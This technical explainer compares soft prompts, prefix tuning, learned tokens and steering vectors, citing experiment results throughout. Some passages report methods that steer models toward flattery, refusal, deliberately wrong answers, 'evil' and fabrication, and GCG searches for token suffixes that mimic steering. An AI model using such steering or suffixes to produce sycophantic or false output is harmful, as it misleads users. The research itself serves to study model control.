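| Prompt tuning | 20 input vectors in front of the text | 81,920 |
| P-tuning | 20 input vectors placed among ordinary words | 81,920 |
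| Prefix tuning | Keys and values for 20 positions in all 32 layers | 1,310,720 |

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained extra keys and values that later tokens attend to at every layer. Training these directly was unstable, so they used a large network to produce the prefix from a smaller set of numbers, then discarded the network after training. They tested the method on turning tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. With GPT-2 Medium, a prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, while fine-tuning the whole model scored 68.2. Training vectors at the input alone scored only 62.2 with ten vectors and 61.9 with twenty.

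That result may not apply to models larger than GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. Lester and colleagues found that the gap between input vectors and fine-tuning shrank as models grew, and that the two performed equally well at 11 billion parameters. But they measured this on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with mostly short answers, such as yes or no. Neither experiment shows whether input vectors alone can make a large model write whole paragraphs in a particular manner.

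*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-tuning, which mixes trained vectors with ordinary text. A small network generates the vectors together so that they depend on one another. To retrieve facts from BERT, the team placed three vectors before the subject, three after it and three after the blank. The model filled in the right word 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 43.3 percent with AutoPrompt's tokens and 31.1 percent with handwritten prompts. The team froze the model's weights in this test but trained them along with the vectors on SuperGLUE, so the SuperGLUE results don't measure what a prompt can do alone. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports that a later version, P-tuning v2, puts trainable vectors in every layer. This makes it similar to prefix tuning.

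### Length and starting point

Lester and colleagues tried soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, but going beyond 20 added little. The 11-billion-parameter model did well with a single vector. In Li and Liang's experiments, the best prefix length was about 10 positions for the restaurant sentences and 200 for summarizing news. Prefixes longer than these fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on new inputs.

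A soft prompt's starting values matter most when the model is small or the examples are few. Lester and colleagues compared starting from random numbers, embeddings of common words, and embeddings of the answers the task allowed. On smaller models, the allowed answers worked best, but the differences disappeared at 11 billion parameters. With small training sets, Li and Liang found that random starts gave poor results that varied widely between runs. Starting from real words, even irrelevant ones such as "elephant", helped considerably, and words related to the task did slightly better.

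Training can also start from a complete sentence. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes looking up the embeddings of a text prompt's tokens, then training those vectors freely. The editor's best readable instruction, which won 16 of 20 comparisons, is about 20 tokens long. A soft prompt that started from it would initially have exactly the same effect, and training could then adjust it to capture what the words missed.

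### Learned words

A single token can help a model more than a correct description. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved accuracy substantially more than adding a description of the operation. Neither the name nor a description helped with the related operation XNOR, whose name appears about 15 times less often in print. Berthon and colleagues suggest that a model learns a procedure by repeatedly seeing its name in use. Training a learned word is an attempt to deliberately create a token that helps in the same way as "XOR".

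Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven concepts on Gemma 3 4B. They initialized each word's vector with the embedding of "accurate" or "single". Every training question ended with "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. They used 700 questions and sampled three answers to each, for 2,100 training instances per concept.

Their loss uses the model's ordinary answers as well as the exemplars. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log probability of an answer. Then

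loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(exemplar) − Δ(ordinary answer)]) − log σ(β × Δ(exemplar)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. The first term rewards the word for favoring the exemplar over the ordinary answer. The second rewards it for making the exemplar itself more probable.

Suppose β = 0.2. At the start both changes are zero, and the loss is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39. If the exemplar's log probability rises by 10 and the ordinary answer's falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18. If they fall by 10 and 25, the first term is still 0.05 because the two changes still differ by 15, but the second term rises to 2.13, which penalizes lowering the probability of both answers.

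This loss gives a soft prompt some of the contrast that a steering vector gets by subtraction. A change that raises the probability of both answers equally, such as better prediction of their shared topic, doesn't affect the first term. The editor could use this loss because she already has the model's ordinary answers to her 100 questions.

### How well learned words control answers

Hewitt and colleagues tested the words on 100 new questions. The last three columns give the percentage of the gap closed by a word trained with the preference loss, a word trained on likelihood alone, and a prompt with ten examples.

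| Concept (measure) | Ordinary answers | Exemplars | Preference loss | Likelihood loss | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 36 | 4 | not tested |
| Short (words) | 787 | 90 | 105 | 103 | not tested |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98 | 99 | 71 |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 103 | 30 | 13 |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103 | 65 | 30 |
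| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95 | 79 | 67 |
| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103 | 110 | 49 |
| Average | | | 92 | 70 | 46 |

The preference loss did best overall and clearly failed only on long text. There it closed 36 percent of the gap in length, producing answers of roughly 1,040 words instead of 1,512. A detailed written instruction based on the model's own descriptions of the word closed only 39 percent, so Gemma 3 4B may have trouble writing at that length.

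The ten-example prompt, which showed a good and a bad answer to each question, closed 46 percent of the gap on five concepts, while the learned words closed about 100 percent. Much of this difference may arise because Gemma, a small model, has limited ability to learn from a prompt. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 96 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86 percent. Some of the scores behind those averages exceeded 100 percent, including 140 percent for Flash's use of "like". Capping each score at 100 percent lowers the averages to 85 and 83 percent, still far above Gemma's. Hewitt and colleagues didn't train words for the Gemini models, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned words would still outperform the prompt on a stronger model.

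They also trained words for five AxBench concepts, such as references to islands or to salaries and payments. On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 2, answers averaged 1.79 with the learned words, 1.82 with a full description of the concept, and 0.11 with neither, so the words closed about 98 percent of the gap. The payments word did worst, at 1.54 against 1.72 for the description, mainly because its answers strayed from the question.

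### Using the word in other sentences

A word that works in its training sentence may not work as well in others. On the five concepts other than length, words trained with one template closed 101 percent of the gap in that template, but only 75 percent on average across a set of templates that included new phrasings such as "Answer in a … manner". Training with ten phrasings and six negated ones, for about ten times as many steps, raised that average to 96 percent. Adding a penalty that kept the vector from growing unusually long raised it to 105 percent. However, requests for two concepts at once closed only 54 percent of the gap with the penalty, compared with 76 percent without it.

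A model may also be able to produce a concept on request without being able to recognize it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in pilot runs on Qwen3.5 4B and 9B. When they trained words only on requests for an answer, the model could not reliably match the words to texts in 11 of 12 combinations of concept, model and loss. Training on direct questions, such as which of two texts contained more of the concept, succeeded in almost every run. For words trained on requests, the preference loss did better on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, so Hewitt and colleagues' ranking of the two losses may not hold generally. Africa and Holmes then trained words for models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, using about a thousand matched pairs for each, to limit what models learn from harmful training data.

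Training on direct questions could help the editor with grading. If the model learned to tell which answers have the quality she has in mind, it could judge new answers without a description of it. Like any classifier, though, it might rely on an irrelevant difference such as length.

### Comparison with low-rank fine-tuning

Training a single vector may make it unnecessary to change the model's weights. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares learned words with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains small corrections to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. On Mistral 7B, their LoRA setup trained 3,407,872 numbers, 832 times as many as the 4,096 in a learned word.

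They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren, using 1,030 questions and the preference loss. For comparison, they gave the untrained model the written instruction that had produced the exemplars.

| Method | Short: average words | Short: gap closed | Children: score out of 10 | Children: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted model | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
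| Written instruction | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| Learned word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Exemplars | 41.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |

LoRA's average for short answers is misleading because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Its median answer had 75.5 words, which closes 86.9 percent of the gap. Each pass through the data took 50 to 54 minutes for the words and 80 to 89 for LoRA.

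Park and colleagues call their comparison limited because they didn't look for the best fine-tuning settings. They used the same settings for both methods, including the step size, but settings that work for training 4,096 numbers may not work for 3.4 million. The repeated text also suggests that the fine-tuning went wrong. The results show that a learned word can work well with very few trained numbers, but not that it beats well-tuned LoRA.

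The learned word also gave some control over degree. In one example, asking for a "not" or "anti-" version of the children's word made an explanation progressively more technical. But using both words in one request closed only 23.4 percent of the gap for children's answers, so the two interfered with each other.

### Most of these concepts already had a description

The written instruction matched the learned word on short answers and beat it on children's answers because Park and colleagues had chosen concepts that are easy to describe. Hewitt and colleagues also chose seven concepts that are easy to describe, and used instructions such as "Be as concise as possible" to generate the exemplars. For the AxBench concepts, Gemma wrote the exemplars itself from the full descriptions, so training only had to compress the effect of a prompt that already worked into one vector.

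Other recent work also starts from descriptions. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one vector for each of 15 behaviors, such as answering in French. They trained each vector on 50,000 prompts so that the model's token probabilities with the vector matched those with a written instruction. Each vector was about as effective as its instruction. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a single vector on definitions of a concept.

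These experiments show that a vector can store a concept that the model already understands from words. The editor needs training to find a concept that nobody has put into words. As with pasted examples, the target must not differ too much from what the model learned in its original training. Berthon and colleagues explain that soft prompts have this limit because the frozen weights must already contain the mechanisms for the new task.

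The closest test of the editor's case is still Hewitt and colleagues' word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The word beat five examples in the prompt, 67 percent to 28 percent. The team did not describe this quality in an instruction. They sampled many answers from Gemini and kept those that scored high enough.

Brevity may explain much of that success. The team trained this word together with one for short answers and one for answers with many numbers, and the word for short answers produced answers that met the Gemini criterion even more often, 72 percent of the time. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the model didn't just shorten everything, because only 4 percent of its answers were short when they asked for a probable answer with many numbers. But only 24 percent of the answers to that request met the Gemini criterion, compared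 with 11 percent for the prompt with examples. The word seems to have captured something besides brevity, but much less than the 67 percent suggests.

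## How a soft prompt differs from a steering vector

For Llama 3.1 8B, a learned word and a steering vector are both lists of 4,096 numbers, and neither changes the model's weights. The steering recipe adds its vector directly to the residual stream at every answer token, whereas a soft prompt occupies its own positions, so it can influence the answer only through attention.

### What a prefix does to one attention head

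An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a vector called a query, q, and compares it with the key k of every position so far. Position j gets the score s_j = exp(q·k_j/√n), where n is the length of a key. The head's output is the average of the values v, weighted by these scores:

old output = Σ s_j v_j / Σ s_j.

Call the sum of the scores A. Now add a prefix, whose own keys have scores that sum to P. The head averages over everything:

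new output = (Σ s_j v_j over the input + Σ s_i v_i over the prefix) / (A + P).

The first sum equals A times the old output. The second equals P times the prefix average, which is the average of the prefix's values weighted by their scores. If λ = P/(A + P) is the prefix's share of the attention, then

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × prefix average.

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) shows that prefix tuning changes the output by λ × (prefix average − old output). Both λ and the prefix average depend on the query, so the change varies from token to token, whereas steering adds the same αv to every token.

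Suppose two tokens both have an old output of (1, 0) and a prefix average of (0, 2). If the prefix takes 25 percent of the first token's attention and 5 percent of the second's, the new outputs are (0.75, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.1). Adding the steering vector (−0.25, 0.5) to the old outputs would turn both into (0.75, 0.5).

Steering with α = 0 gives back the original model, but a prefix has no equivalent setting. Because exp is always positive, λ never reaches zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prefix tuning as an extension of the network that never exactly reproduces the original model.

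The formula also applies to soft prompts, but their keys and values are less free to vary because the frozen layers compute them from the trained input vectors. Li and Liang rank prefix tuning as the most expressive method, followed by trained input vectors and then text prompts.

### Dilution in long texts

If all attention scores are equal, ten prefix vectors receive 10/60 of the attention over a 50-token input, or 17 percent, and 10/510 over a 500-token input, or 2 percent. The editor's soft prompt would therefore lose influence even within one answer. After a 50-token question, its share would fall from 17 percent at the start of a 300-token answer to 10/360, or 3 percent, at the end. By then, the earlier sentences of the answer may help sustain the quality.

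Training can counteract dilution by raising the prefix's scores. For the prefix to keep one sixth of the attention over a 500-token input, each of its ten vectors needs ten times the average score, so its scaled query-key product must be higher by ln 10, or about 2.3. But with those scores, the prefix would take two thirds of the attention over a 50-token input.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, blame this trade-off for the poor results of prefix tuning on modern language models. Their alternative takes the prefix out of the average:

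new output = old output + φ(q)·M,

where φ is a fixed function of the query and M is a trained matrix. This resembles steering with a vector that varies by token, and long inputs do not dilute it. With few training examples, it beat prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points over six settings and LoRA fine-tuning by 8.1. The matrix can also represent more than a prefix can, so the gain may not come only from avoiding dilution.

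Text prompts have a similar problem in theory. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* considers prompts of bounded length and proves that those much shorter than the task rarely help a model that fails without them. Prompts much longer than the task tend to make the model give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token.

### Whether a prefix changes attention patterns

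Petrov, Torr and Bibi argued in 2023 that prefix tuning can only bias the output of an attention layer and cannot change the relative attention the layer gives to the input tokens. If the prefix takes a fraction λ of a head's attention, each input token keeps 1 − λ of what it had. For example, if two tokens had 60 and 40 percent and the prefix takes a quarter, they keep 45 and 30 percent. The ratio is still three to two, so the prefix cannot make the head favor the second token.

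This holds for a single layer whose inputs stay the same. In the next layer, the queries and keys come from vectors that the prefix has altered, so the ratios can change. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that prefix tuning significantly changed attention patterns in large language models, and more so with longer prefixes. Prefix tuning still performed badly, so they reject fixed attention patterns as the explanation for its poor performance.

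A steering vector can change the pattern in the very next layer. Suppose it shifts every query by a and every key by b. Leaving aside normalization and position information, the product behind each score becomes

(q + a)·(k_j + b) = q·k_j + a·k_j + (q + a)·b.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the head divides by the total. The term a·k_j differs between tokens, so attention shifts toward tokens whose keys point in the direction of a.

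### Targets that no soft prompt can reach

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and proves that a soft prompt can make it approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. The prompt works like an index number that selects one of many functions built into the network, a design that ordinary language models don't use.

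For a single-layer transformer, under mild assumptions, they also constructed two examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit. Both inputs end in the same token, so they have the same final query and the same prefix average. In a simplified version, the old outputs are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the targets are (1, 0) and (1, 1). To reach the first target, the prefix average must have 0 as its second number. The second output's second number is then 1 − λ, which is always less than the required 1. Adding the vector (1, 0) to both old outputs gives the targets exactly.

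In one layer, neither method can do everything that the other can. A prefix could come close to adding a constant vector by combining a tiny λ with enormous values, provided that both inputs gave the prefix the same share of attention. But with a prefix average of (2, 0) and λ = 0.5, the same two old outputs become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and adding a single vector can't produce both changes.

In experiments on three such two-example sets, lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error beyond a certain point, while LoRA brought the error almost to zero. For deeper networks, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved a limit only for prompts whose vectors are restricted in size, and only when each layer changes its input gently enough. Under those conditions, no prompt can make two different inputs give the same output. When they trained a soft prompt on LLaMA 7B, its vectors kept growing until the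 loss leveled off, which fits the idea that prompts with small vectors are less capable.

They also proved that for some sets of n examples, a single layer needs at least n prompt vectors to reproduce every final token exactly. In the worst case, the editor would need 100 vectors to memorize 100 answers. She wants to capture the quality the answers share, not memorize them, so this result is little help in estimating how many vectors she needs.

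Genewein and colleagues tested a limit closer to her problem. They tried to adapt their coin-flip networks, a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network), to a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors gave optimal predictions, but none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips did. The soft prompt put the network into states that no six real flips produce. After six flips with one head, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.25. With no heads, it gives 0.125, and more flips would still shift either estimate.

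The soft prompt failed, however, when the target was a mixture of two coins, with biases of 20 and 80 percent. It improved predictions but did not make them optimal, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. Fine-tuning all the weights succeeded, and so did LoRA on the transformer. Soft prompts were subject to the same limit as real examples, although the theory that predicts this limit does not strictly cover them. A soft prompt might therefore blend the manners of two librarians, just as pasted examples might. Steering vectors might fail in the same way, but Genewein and colleagues did not test them.

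### Prompting written as an activation edit

The comparison also works in the other direction, by treating a prompt as a kind of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte take an answer that a model wrote under a steering prompt, run the model on it with and without that prompt, and subtract:

edit at token i = activation with the prompt − activation without it.

Any prompt has such an edit, so the definition alone does not make prompting and steering equivalent. They would be equivalent if every edit had the same direction and size.

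The sizes vary in a pattern, however. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, acted most strongly at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery. Constant steering applies the same strength at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore designed what they call prompt steering replacement models, which keep a single direction z but let the strength vary:

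h becomes h + α × g(h) × z, where g(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

The vector w and the number b determine how strongly to steer at each token, based on that token's activation. The model learns z, w and b from answers written under a prompt that works, either by matching the prompt's activations or by making those answers probable. The edit can apply at one layer or all layers.

They tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. For each trait, the model answered 20 training questions ten times under each of five instructions, and two language-model judges filtered out answers that were incoherent or lacked the trait. The table gives trait scores out of 100 on 20 new questions, at steering strengths where the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. All the steering methods in the table except the difference of means were trained to match activations.

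| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The difference of means, which the editor would use, did worst. Varying the strength helped considerably when the edit was confined to one layer, but it made little difference when every layer had its own edit, so varying the strength isn't essential for matching a prompt's behavior.

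Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison of activations suggests why. They measured how far each method's edits were from the prompt's, on a scale where 1 is the distance with no steering. Single-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer they edited but below 1 in later layers. The frozen layers apparently turn part of a uniform edit into the uneven pattern a prompt produces. From the tenth layer on, the all-layer replacement model was closer to the prompt than differently worded instructions for the same trait were to one another.

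The method did less well on formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or adding a title. Prompting achieved 61.8 to 85.7 percent compliance on four models, and the best all-layer replacement models achieved 61.1 to 71.9 percent. For several instructions, training barely brought the activations closer to those produced by the prompt, so one direction per layer is probably not enough to represent these instructions. Combining the prompt with a single-layer replacement model worked best, with 83.2 to 93.1 percent compliance.

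On AxBench, which covers 500 concepts for each model, the all-layer replacement model beat prompting 0.871 to 0.731 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 to 1.075 on Gemma 2 9B. On the 2B model, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

All these tests began with a written instruction that worked, and the editor has no such instruction. She could use her 100 pasted pairs as the prompt instead, since the definition of the edit allows any prompt. If a replacement model learned to imitate their effect, she could drop the 30,000 tokens from each call. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test this.

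### Steering only the prompt tokens

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, tried a method partway between a soft prompt and a steering vector. It adds a trained vector to the residual stream at one layer, but only at a few prompt tokens, typically the first two and the last two. This changes those tokens' keys and values in later layers. The vector affects the answer only indirectly, because the answer's tokens attend to those keys and values, much as they would attend to a trained prefix.

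The team trained each vector on 72 examples of a concept, with ordinary answers as a contrast, so the editor has enough data to train one. On AxBench, the prompt-only vectors scored 0.803 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.102 on Qwen 2.5 32B. Vectors trained the same way but added at every token scored 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982 on the same models, and written prompts scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060.

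The difference in side effects was much larger. The next table shows the results when the model had to solve arithmetic word problems while expressing a concept. Each cell gives the percentage of correct solutions, then the steering score on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Written prompt | 61.0; 1.03 | 88.6; 1.33 | 93.4; 1.47 |
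| Vector at every token | 5.6; 0.70 | 4.2; 0.75 | 6.9; 0.90 |
| Vector at prompt tokens only | 50.3; 0.39 | 66.8; 0.58 | 79.2; 1.08 |

Steering every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, while steering only prompt tokens preserved most of it. On the two Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors had lower steering scores than the vectors applied to every token. Dilution would produce that result, since only four tokens were altered in prompts of about 1,000 tokens. On Qwen, the prompt-only vectors had the higher score, partly because steering every token made the answers worse.

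Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for prompt tokens differs from the best direction for the whole text. The editor would therefore have to train a new vector for her four prompt tokens rather than apply her difference of means to them.

### Where prompting ends

Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Ostermann and colleagues classify soft prompts as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, along with LoRA, rather than as prompting or steering, even though soft prompts leave the weights unchanged. *HyperPELT* (2022) goes further and treats the vectors of a prefix as approximately part of the model's weights. A steering vector could be treated the same way. The blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (Bao, 2026) describes it as a bias that does not depend on the input, and many networks have such biases among their weights.

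One way to separate prompting from steering is by where the learned numbers enter the model. By this test, soft prompts count as prompting because they enter at the input. Prefix tuning is the closest relative of the soft prompt, but it counts as steering because it sets keys and values inside the model. Bao instead separates methods that lengthen the context, including prefix tuning, from methods that edit existing activations in place.

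This boundary partly disappears for prompt-only steering. In a chat model, every prompt begins with formatting markers. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at these markers are the same whatever question follows. Adding a fixed vector to them gives another set of fixed vectors, so at these positions the method is equivalent to a soft prompt that enters at a middle layer. This equivalence doesn't hold at the markers after the question, because their activations can carry information about it.

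We can also group the methods by the access someone needs to use the result. Finding a string of tokens with gradients requires white-box access, but anyone can then paste the string into a chat window. A soft prompt requires a model that accepts vectors in place of text, so it belongs with prefix tuning and steering.

The methods can also be compared in a third way, by whether text could produce the same input. Pasted examples and hard prompts are already text. Text can almost never reproduce a trained soft prompt, because the prompt's vectors don't match real tokens. Mishra and colleagues show that the same is true of steered activations.

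Short text prompts can produce only a minute fraction of the possible sets of answers to the editor's 100 questions. There are roughly 10^90 possible 20-token prompts, and each leads to one set of answers if the model always picks the most probable token. But there are about 10^135,000 possible sets of 300-token answers. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves a more general result: for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers using text prompts of bounded length. Nearly all possible sets of answers are nonsense, however, so neither result rules out a text prompt that produces the editor's quality.

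Which line to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dilution and side effects depend mainly on whether a method works through attention or edits the answer's own activations, so soft prompts belong with text when comparing those effects. The second and third lines matter more for users who can only send text. If a soft prompt matched a steering vector on the editor's questions, it would show that changing the input is enough to produce the behavior, but these users would still need a string of real tokens that does the same.

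## Reproducing a steering vector's effect with a prompt

Suppose the editor's steering vector works well, but its users can only send text. They need a string of real tokens with the same effect. Two works from 2026 seem to disagree about whether such a string exists. Mishra and colleagues prove that text almost surely never puts a model into exactly the state that steering does. Akar, however, found 20-token strings that made a model answer in German almost as often as steering did.

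### Why no text matches exactly

The theorem concerns the residual stream at any chosen layer. Steer the model on one prompt, then run it normally on a different prompt. The probability is zero that the steered vector at a position in the first equals the ordinary vector at a position in the second. This probability is over the random weights with which training starts. The argument has five steps:

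1. Choose a steered prompt and a candidate prompt, and let g be the squared distance between their two vectors. A match means g = 0.
2. Treat g as a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, which means that a power series gives its exact values around every point. The steering vector doesn't change this, because it is a difference between average activations, which are themselves real-analytic.
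3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, (w² − 1)² is zero only at w = 1 and w = −1, and a randomly drawn w has no chance of hitting either.
4. Show that g is not zero everywhere. One set of weights with g above zero is enough, and Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for each way in which two prompts can differ.
5. Repeat this for every candidate. Prompts are countable, meaning that someone could number them all, even with no limit on length. A countable list of zero probabilities still adds up to zero.

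Activation space is continuous, but text prompts can produce only a discrete set of points in it. Adding a steering vector to the activations from one prompt therefore almost never gives activations that another prompt could produce.

Mishra and colleagues cover trained models by building on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations and that this remains true after a finite number of training steps. For a difference-of-means vector like the editor's, they also assume that each side of the contrast has at least two texts, that some text on one side differs in length from one on the other, and that no position has the same token in every text on one side. Strictly, the last assumption fails for chat models, where every text begins with the same marker. This is probably harmless, because the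 proof uses the assumption to exclude contrast sets that line up exactly with the two prompts being compared.

Even if v is the exact difference between the two activations at one position, so that adding it makes them match there, they almost surely differ again at the next position. In experiments on small models, none of the prompts that Mishra and colleagues tried reproduced the steered activations.

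### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show how close a prompt's activations can come to the steered ones. Suppose activations were single numbers and text could produce only whole numbers. Steering from 5 to 5.37 would give a value that no text produces, but so would steering from 5 to 5.000001. The theorem applies equally to a steering vector a millionth of its usual size, which wouldn't noticeably change the answers. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

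A short prompt probably can't closely reproduce a steering vector's effect on all 4,096 activation values. Even if we record only whether each value is high or low, there are 2^4,096 combinations, or about 10^1,233, and the 10^90 possible 20-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of them. But an answer may not depend on every value, so a prompt might match the ones that affect it.

The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with identical last-token activations at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but found some after rounding to 4 bits. These tests compared prompts only with each other, not with steered states, but they suggest that rounding rarely makes different states identical except at very low precision.

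Different states can also produce the same answer. If the best German token has a score of 5 and the best English token has 3, a model that always picks the highest score will still choose German after any change that narrows the gap by less than 2. The proof by Mishra and colleagues covers only internal states, although they sometimes write as if no prompt could produce steered behavior. The proof is therefore compatible with the belief model, which treats examples and steering as affecting answers in the same way.

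The theorem does not cover soft prompts, because their vectors vary continuously and so are uncountable. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves nearly the opposite for continuous inputs. If the input vector at every position can be chosen freely, a standard transformer can almost always produce any desired set of output vectors.

The proof starts with a single layer, which computes x + f(normalized x). Normalization limits the size of the input to f, so the output of f has some maximum size M. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, M is 2 and the desired output is 10. The layer's output is at most 10 when x = 8 and at least 10 when x = 12. The output is continuous in x, so it must equal 10 somewhere between those two values. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to vectors, and the result still holds when layers are stacked.

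A soft prompt has much less freedom because the question's embeddings stay fixed. Twenty vectors contain 81,920 adjustable numbers, while the activations at one layer over a 300-token answer contain about 1.2 million. A smooth function of 81,920 numbers can't cover a 1.2-million-dimensional space, so a soft prompt can match only a vanishingly small share of the possible activations over a whole answer. This count doesn't rule out a match at a few positions.

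### Searching for text that imitates steering

Akar tried to match steered activations at only a few positions. In a chat model, some of the formatting markers come between the question and the answer. They are the same for every question, and every answer begins right after them. Akar's method works as follows:

1. Collect German questions with German answers, along with their English counterparts. At each of four layers ℓ, subtract the mean English activation from the mean German one to get a steering vector v_ℓ.
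2. Run the model on a new English question, add αv_ℓ at the markers and record the resulting activations as the target.
3. Append a 20-token suffix to the question, run the model without steering and record the activations at the same markers.
4. Use GCG, the token search described earlier, to change the suffix so as to minimize

loss = Σ ‖activation with suffix − steered activation‖²,

where the sum runs over the four layers and all the markers. If a steered vector were (2.0, 0.6) and the suffix produced (1.7, 1.0), that position would add 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 to the loss.

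Akar used 30 English test questions and fitted a separate suffix to each. An answer counted as German if a language-detection program identified it as German and it didn't just repeat itself. On Gemma 2 2B, steering directly at the markers produced German answers to 27 questions (90.0 percent), and the suffixes did so for 26 (86.7 percent). The search toward a fixed German sentence, described earlier, reached 36.7 percent on this model.

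The suffixes also worked on Qwen3 1.7B (96.7 percent), Qwen3 4B (96.7 percent) and Llama 3.2 3B (100 percent). Akar scored direct steering only on Gemma, so it is unclear how the suffixes compare with steering vectors on these three models.

The suffixes for Gemma succeeded on 53.3 percent of questions when the target strength was α = 1 and 86.7 percent when it was α = 2. The choice of loss also mattered. A loss from an earlier method, based on the angle between the activations and the steering vector, reached 53.3 percent at the same markers.

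These results don't contradict the theorem. The search reduces the distance to the steered activations but doesn't have to eliminate it, and the language detector accepts any German answer, even one very different from the steered answer. Mishra and colleagues also consider steering at every position, while Akar's suffixes imitate it only at the markers. Once an answer begins in German, its own words make further German more likely.

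Matching more positions made the search less successful. A suffix can't affect the question before it, so Akar also tried placing the optimized tokens first. These prefixes succeeded on 60.0 percent of questions when the target was set only at the markers. The rate fell to 33.3 percent when Akar also steered and matched the question's tokens.

Quoting the editor's saved answers in the prompt doesn't lower the loss in this search, whereas it could if the search maximized their likelihood. Her answers affect the loss only through the steering vector, and the subtraction has already removed much of their subject matter. But the search would still reproduce any irrelevant difference that the vector contains.

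### One suffix for many questions

The editor needs one prompt that works on any question, so Akar fitted each suffix to 20 training questions at once and tested it on 30 new ones. In a second version, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the 250-step search, which then continued from the rewritten text. The table gives the percentage of answers in German.

| Model | Training questions | New questions | New questions, with rewriting |
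|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.0 | 73.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.0 | 80.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 |

The suffixes that had not been rewritten varied widely in how well they transferred to other models. The Gemma 2 2B suffix worked on 65 percent of the training questions with the older Gemma 1.1 2B but only 5 percent with the larger Gemma 2 9B. The Qwen3 1.7B suffix worked on 95 percent with Qwen2.5 1.5B and 60 percent with Qwen3 4B. The rewritten Gemma suffix transferred much better, working on 83.3 percent of new questions with the older Gemma model and 100 percent with Gemma 2 9B.

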